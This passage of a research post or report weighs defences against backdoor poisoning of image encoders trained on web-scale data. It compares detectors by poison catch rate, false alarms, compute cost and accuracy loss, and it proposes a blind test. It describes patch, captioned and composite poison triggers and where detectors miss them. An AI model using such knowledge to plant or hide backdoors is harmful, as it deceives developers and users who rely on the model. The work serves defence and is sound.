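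This defence relies on the trusted encoders not having the same backdoor. One of them is DINOv2, which DEFUSE also uses for comparison. If DINOv2 and a newer encoder both learned from the same poisoned web images, they might agree on the wrong answer. A company that trusts two other encoders could also use one of those instead, unless the suspect encoder is much better.

### Where detectors fail

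Chen and colleagues ran several detectors on the same attacks. For image-only training, they used a ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 and the original patch attack. In the harder of their two tests, 1% of the images were poisoned and each detector could delete at most 10% of the data before retraining. Deleting 10% of the data at random would have removed about 10% of the poisons.

| Detector | Image-only attack: poisons removed | Image-only attack: success after retraining | Captioned attack: poisons removed | Captioned attack: success after retraining |
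|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 51.2% | 0% | 95.2% |
| Outlier detector | 8.5% | 70.9% | 93.8% | 2.1% |
| DeDe | 12.2% | 68.7% | 16.0% | 88.3% |
| PatchSearch without its classifier | 23.1% | 58.1% | 11.5% | 87.0% |
| PatchSearch with a classifier | 98.3% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 93.0% |
| DEFUSE | 43.8% | 49.1% | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| DEFUSE with a classifier | 99.8% | 0.1% | 100.0% | 0.1% |

The outlier detector worked well on captioned images but no better than chance on image-only poisons. It looks for examples with few similar ones nearby, and Chen and colleagues say that this isolation doesn't occur in encoders trained on images alone. This is probably because a patched Rottweiler still resembles other Rottweilers, while a patched street scene with a caption about bananas is unlike any other group of examples.

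DeDe seems to have failed because of image size. Its developers had used images 64 pixels wide, while Chen and colleagues used the usual 224. DeDe reconstructed the larger images poorly, so the pixel differences revealed little about the trigger. Success on small images therefore doesn't reliably predict how a detector will perform on web images.

Adding a classifier trained on the detector's best finds made the largest difference. Chen and colleagues trained theirs with 10,000 clean images, whereas Tejankar and colleagues had needed no trusted data. This approach is promising against image-only poisons because the first search has to find only a few of them. But it worked here with about 1,300 poisons in a collection of 127,000 images, a far easier search than finding 650 among 142 million.

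### What it would cost

All of DINOv2's data curation took under 7,700 GPU-hours, so a company that trains large encoders can afford another pass over an image pool as large as DINOv2's. The table scales the published compute requirements of two detectors in proportion to the number of images.

| Task | Measured cost | Cost for 1.2 billion images |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier scoring | 1 hour on an A100 for 2.3 million images | about 520 A100-hours |
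| Training the model that outlier scoring needs, 30 passes | about 100 A100-hours for 2.3 million images | about 52,000 A100-hours |
| PatchSearch, search only | 6 hours on an RTX 3090 for 126,000 images | about 57,000 RTX 3090-hours |
| Training the transformer that PatchSearch needs, 200 passes | about 64 RTX 3090-hours for 126,000 images | about 610,000 RTX 3090-hours |

The outlier detector is advertised as cleaning Conceptual Captions in 15 minutes on four GPUs. That is the time to score 2.3 million images, all that could be downloaded from a collection of nominally about 3 million. It excludes the training run on the suspect data, which took about a hundred times as much computing as the scoring, and the second training run on the cleaned data. At an assumed $2 per A100-hour, scoring 1.2 billion images would cost about $1,000, and the training run before it about $100,000.

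Using an encoder trained on other images would avoid the first training run, but the outlier detector and PatchSearch would probably fail to detect the poison. Both rely on the effect of a trigger that the encoder has learned, and most triggers barely affect clean encoders.

A better way to save compute is to search only the images that survive curation. For DINOv2's 142 million images, outlier scoring would take about 60 A100-hours. The first encoder also doesn't need full training. In one of Tejankar and colleagues' runs, the backdoor was stronger after 60 passes through the data than after 200, though the backdoor for another target took about 100 passes to reach full strength. Large developers make far fewer than 200 passes anyway. At DINOv2's 13.5 passes, training the transformer on 1.2 billion images would take about 41,000 RTX 3090-hours.

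A developer has to train an encoder anyway, and can use it to search the collection for poisoned images before release. Detection then adds only the cost of the search, unless the search finds something and the developer pays for a second training run.

Some of the checks designed for finished encoders would take much more compute if a developer ran them on the whole collection. BackdoorIDS runs the encoder about 190 times per picture. For 1.2 billion pictures, that is roughly 230 billion runs, about 120 times the number of images that DINOv2 processed during training. DEFUSE needs 20 to 30 steps of a large image generator per picture. If that took one second, checking the whole collection would take about 330,000 GPU-hours. These methods make more sense for a company that checks only its own suspicious inputs.

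### A few hundred poisons among 142 million images

Suppose that DINOv2's collection contains 650 poisons, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of the clean images. It would flag about 1.4 million images, and fewer than one in 2,000 of those would be a poison, because the collection has more than 200,000 clean images for every poison.

The table applies measured error rates to the same collection. The false-alarm rates for PatchSearch and DEFUSE are calculated from their published results. The DEFUSE rate comes from the easier of its two tests, in which about half of the pictures apparently had triggers.

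| Detector and test | Poisons caught | Clean images flagged | Number flagged among 142 million | Clean images flagged per poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 100% | 1% | 1.4 million | about 2,200 |
| PatchSearch, BYOL on ImageNet-100 | 98% | about 0.4% | about 540,000 | about 840 |
| Outlier detector, patches with false captions | 95% | 0.25% | about 355,000 | about 575 |
| Outlier detector, patches with true captions | 95% | 11.2% | about 16 million | about 26,000 |
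| DEFUSE, patch attack on ImageNet-100 | 85% | about 20% | about 28 million | about 51,000 |

The PatchSearch row is probably too favourable. When Tejankar and colleagues ran the method on a collection with no poisons, it flagged about 6,000 images, or 5%, because the classifier had no real trigger to find and learned to recognise harmless squares. A web collection with a few poisons per million is closer to that case than to one with 0.5% of its images poisoned. At a 5% rate, PatchSearch would flag about 7 million of DINOv2's images.

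For half of the images it flags to be poisons, a detector must wrongly flag no more than about one clean image in 218,000. ImageNet-100 has only about 127,000 images, too few to measure such a low rate.

Combining two detectors would help if they made different mistakes. If each wrongly flagged 1% of clean images independently, both would flag only about 14,000 of the 142 million, or about 22 for each poisoned image. Real detectors are unlikely to be this independent, since both may wrongly flag the same unusual pictures.

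A developer who only wants to know whether an attack has taken place can check a few flagged images instead of all of them. PatchSearch ranks the images it suspects, and in its successful tests more than 96% of the top 20 were poisons. A person would quickly notice the same coloured square in 20 unrelated photographs. This check would fail if the trigger were too faint for people to see, or if the search never sampled a poison.

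### Discarding the flagged images

Low precision matters less if the developer deletes everything the detector flags. That would remove 1.4 million of 142 million images, or 1%, and DINOv2's developers had already discarded most of their pool for other reasons. Even reviewing all 1.4 million by hand, at ten seconds each, would take about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of work for one person.

Experiments suggest that deletion usually does little harm. Removing 10% of Conceptual Captions left the average accuracy of probes on seven test sets within about a percentage point of the original for most attacks. For one attack with three triggers, the average fell from 57.3% to 54.2%. Conceptual Captions has many useless pictures for a detector to remove. A carefully selected collection has fewer, so deletion may do more harm there.

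An average can also hide which images a detector removes. In a random batch of 2,000 web pictures, a photograph of a rare dog breed may have no close neighbours, so an outlier detector could flag it. DEFUSE tends to give low similarity scores to crowded scenes and pictures with text or several objects. Developers balance their collections to keep unusual content, and a detector could undo part of that work. Developers should therefore compare the encoder's accuracy on rare categories before and after filtering.

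Deleting images can raise the share of poisoned ones in a category if the detector removes clean images and misses poisoned ones. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the attack's success rate rose from 51% to 71% after the outlier detector deleted 10% of the images. But the poison fraction increased by less than 2%, so most of the rise in the success rate probably has another cause, such as chance differences between training runs.

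A 1% loss is reasonable for a detector that has caught the relevant kind of poison in tests, but a 10% or 20% loss is much harder to justify when nobody knows whether the collection contains any poison.

### Defences that don't look for poisons

Some defences avoid false alarms because they don't try to identify individual poisons. The one that needs the least computation is i-CutMix, a change to training that pastes a random piece of one picture into another. This discourages the encoder from relying on a single small patch. In Tejankar and colleagues' tests with a transformer, i-CutMix cut false positives from 1,709 to 242 and raised accuracy on clean pictures from 70.6% to 75.6%. Adding PatchSearch reduced false positives to 19.

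Given those results, a developer has little reason not to try i-CutMix. But encoders trained with it still produced about nine times as many false positives as a clean encoder, and Tejankar and colleagues tested it only against patches pasted on pictures of the target category. Composite poisons already combine pieces of different pictures, so i-CutMix might affect them differently.

In distillation, which Saha and colleagues proposed, the developer trains a new encoder, called the student, to imitate the finished but suspect encoder on clean images only. Those images never contain the trigger, so the student has no chance to copy the suspect encoder's response to it. The table shows the results Tejankar and colleagues report for ImageNet-100 with 1% poisons.

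| Encoder | Accuracy on clean pictures | False positives on triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 49.9% | 23 |
| Poisoned | 50.1% | 1,683 |
| Distilled on clean images, 25% of the collection's size | 44.6% | 38 |
| Distilled on clean images, 10% | 38.3% | 45 |
| Distilled on clean images, 5% | 32.1% | 54 |
| Retrained after PatchSearch | 49.4% | 50 |

Distillation nearly removes the backdoor, and the developer doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like. But it lowers accuracy by at least 5.5 percentage points, and few developers would accept that loss to defend against a threat they have never observed.

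The loss might be smaller at web scale. A quarter of ImageNet-100 is about 32,000 images, while the public research datasets in DINOv2's collection supplied 17.2 million, more than 500 times as many. If accuracy depends mainly on how many images the student learns from, DINOv2's developers already had a large enough set to try this. They would first have to decide whether to trust those datasets, and the student might still lose knowledge of things that appear only in the web images.

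### A convincing test

No published test shows that a detector can find a few hundred image-only poisons in a web-scale collection. Researchers could test this with 100 million public web images. One team would prepare several private copies of the collection, some with 650 poisons, some with 6,500 and some with none. The poisons should include visible patches, faint patterns and composites, with triggers that the detectors' developers have never seen.

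A separate team would run the detectors without knowing which copies were poisoned. It would fix the threshold in advance, for example by allowing each detector to delete 1% of the images, and report all computing time, including any training on the suspect data. The clean copies would show how often a detector falsely flags a whole collection, which matters more to a developer than the error rate on a balanced set.

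The researchers would then train two encoders on each copy, one before filtering and one after. At the speed of Saha and colleagues' original runs, one pass of a ResNet-18 over 100 million images would take about 90 GPU-hours, so one pass for each of the 20 encoders would take about 1,800 GPU-hours. If the unfiltered poisons planted no backdoor, PatchSearch's failure to find one would not be evidence that it works poorly. The researchers should repeat the test on at least one copy with a larger transformer, because it might learn a trigger that the ResNet-18 had missed.
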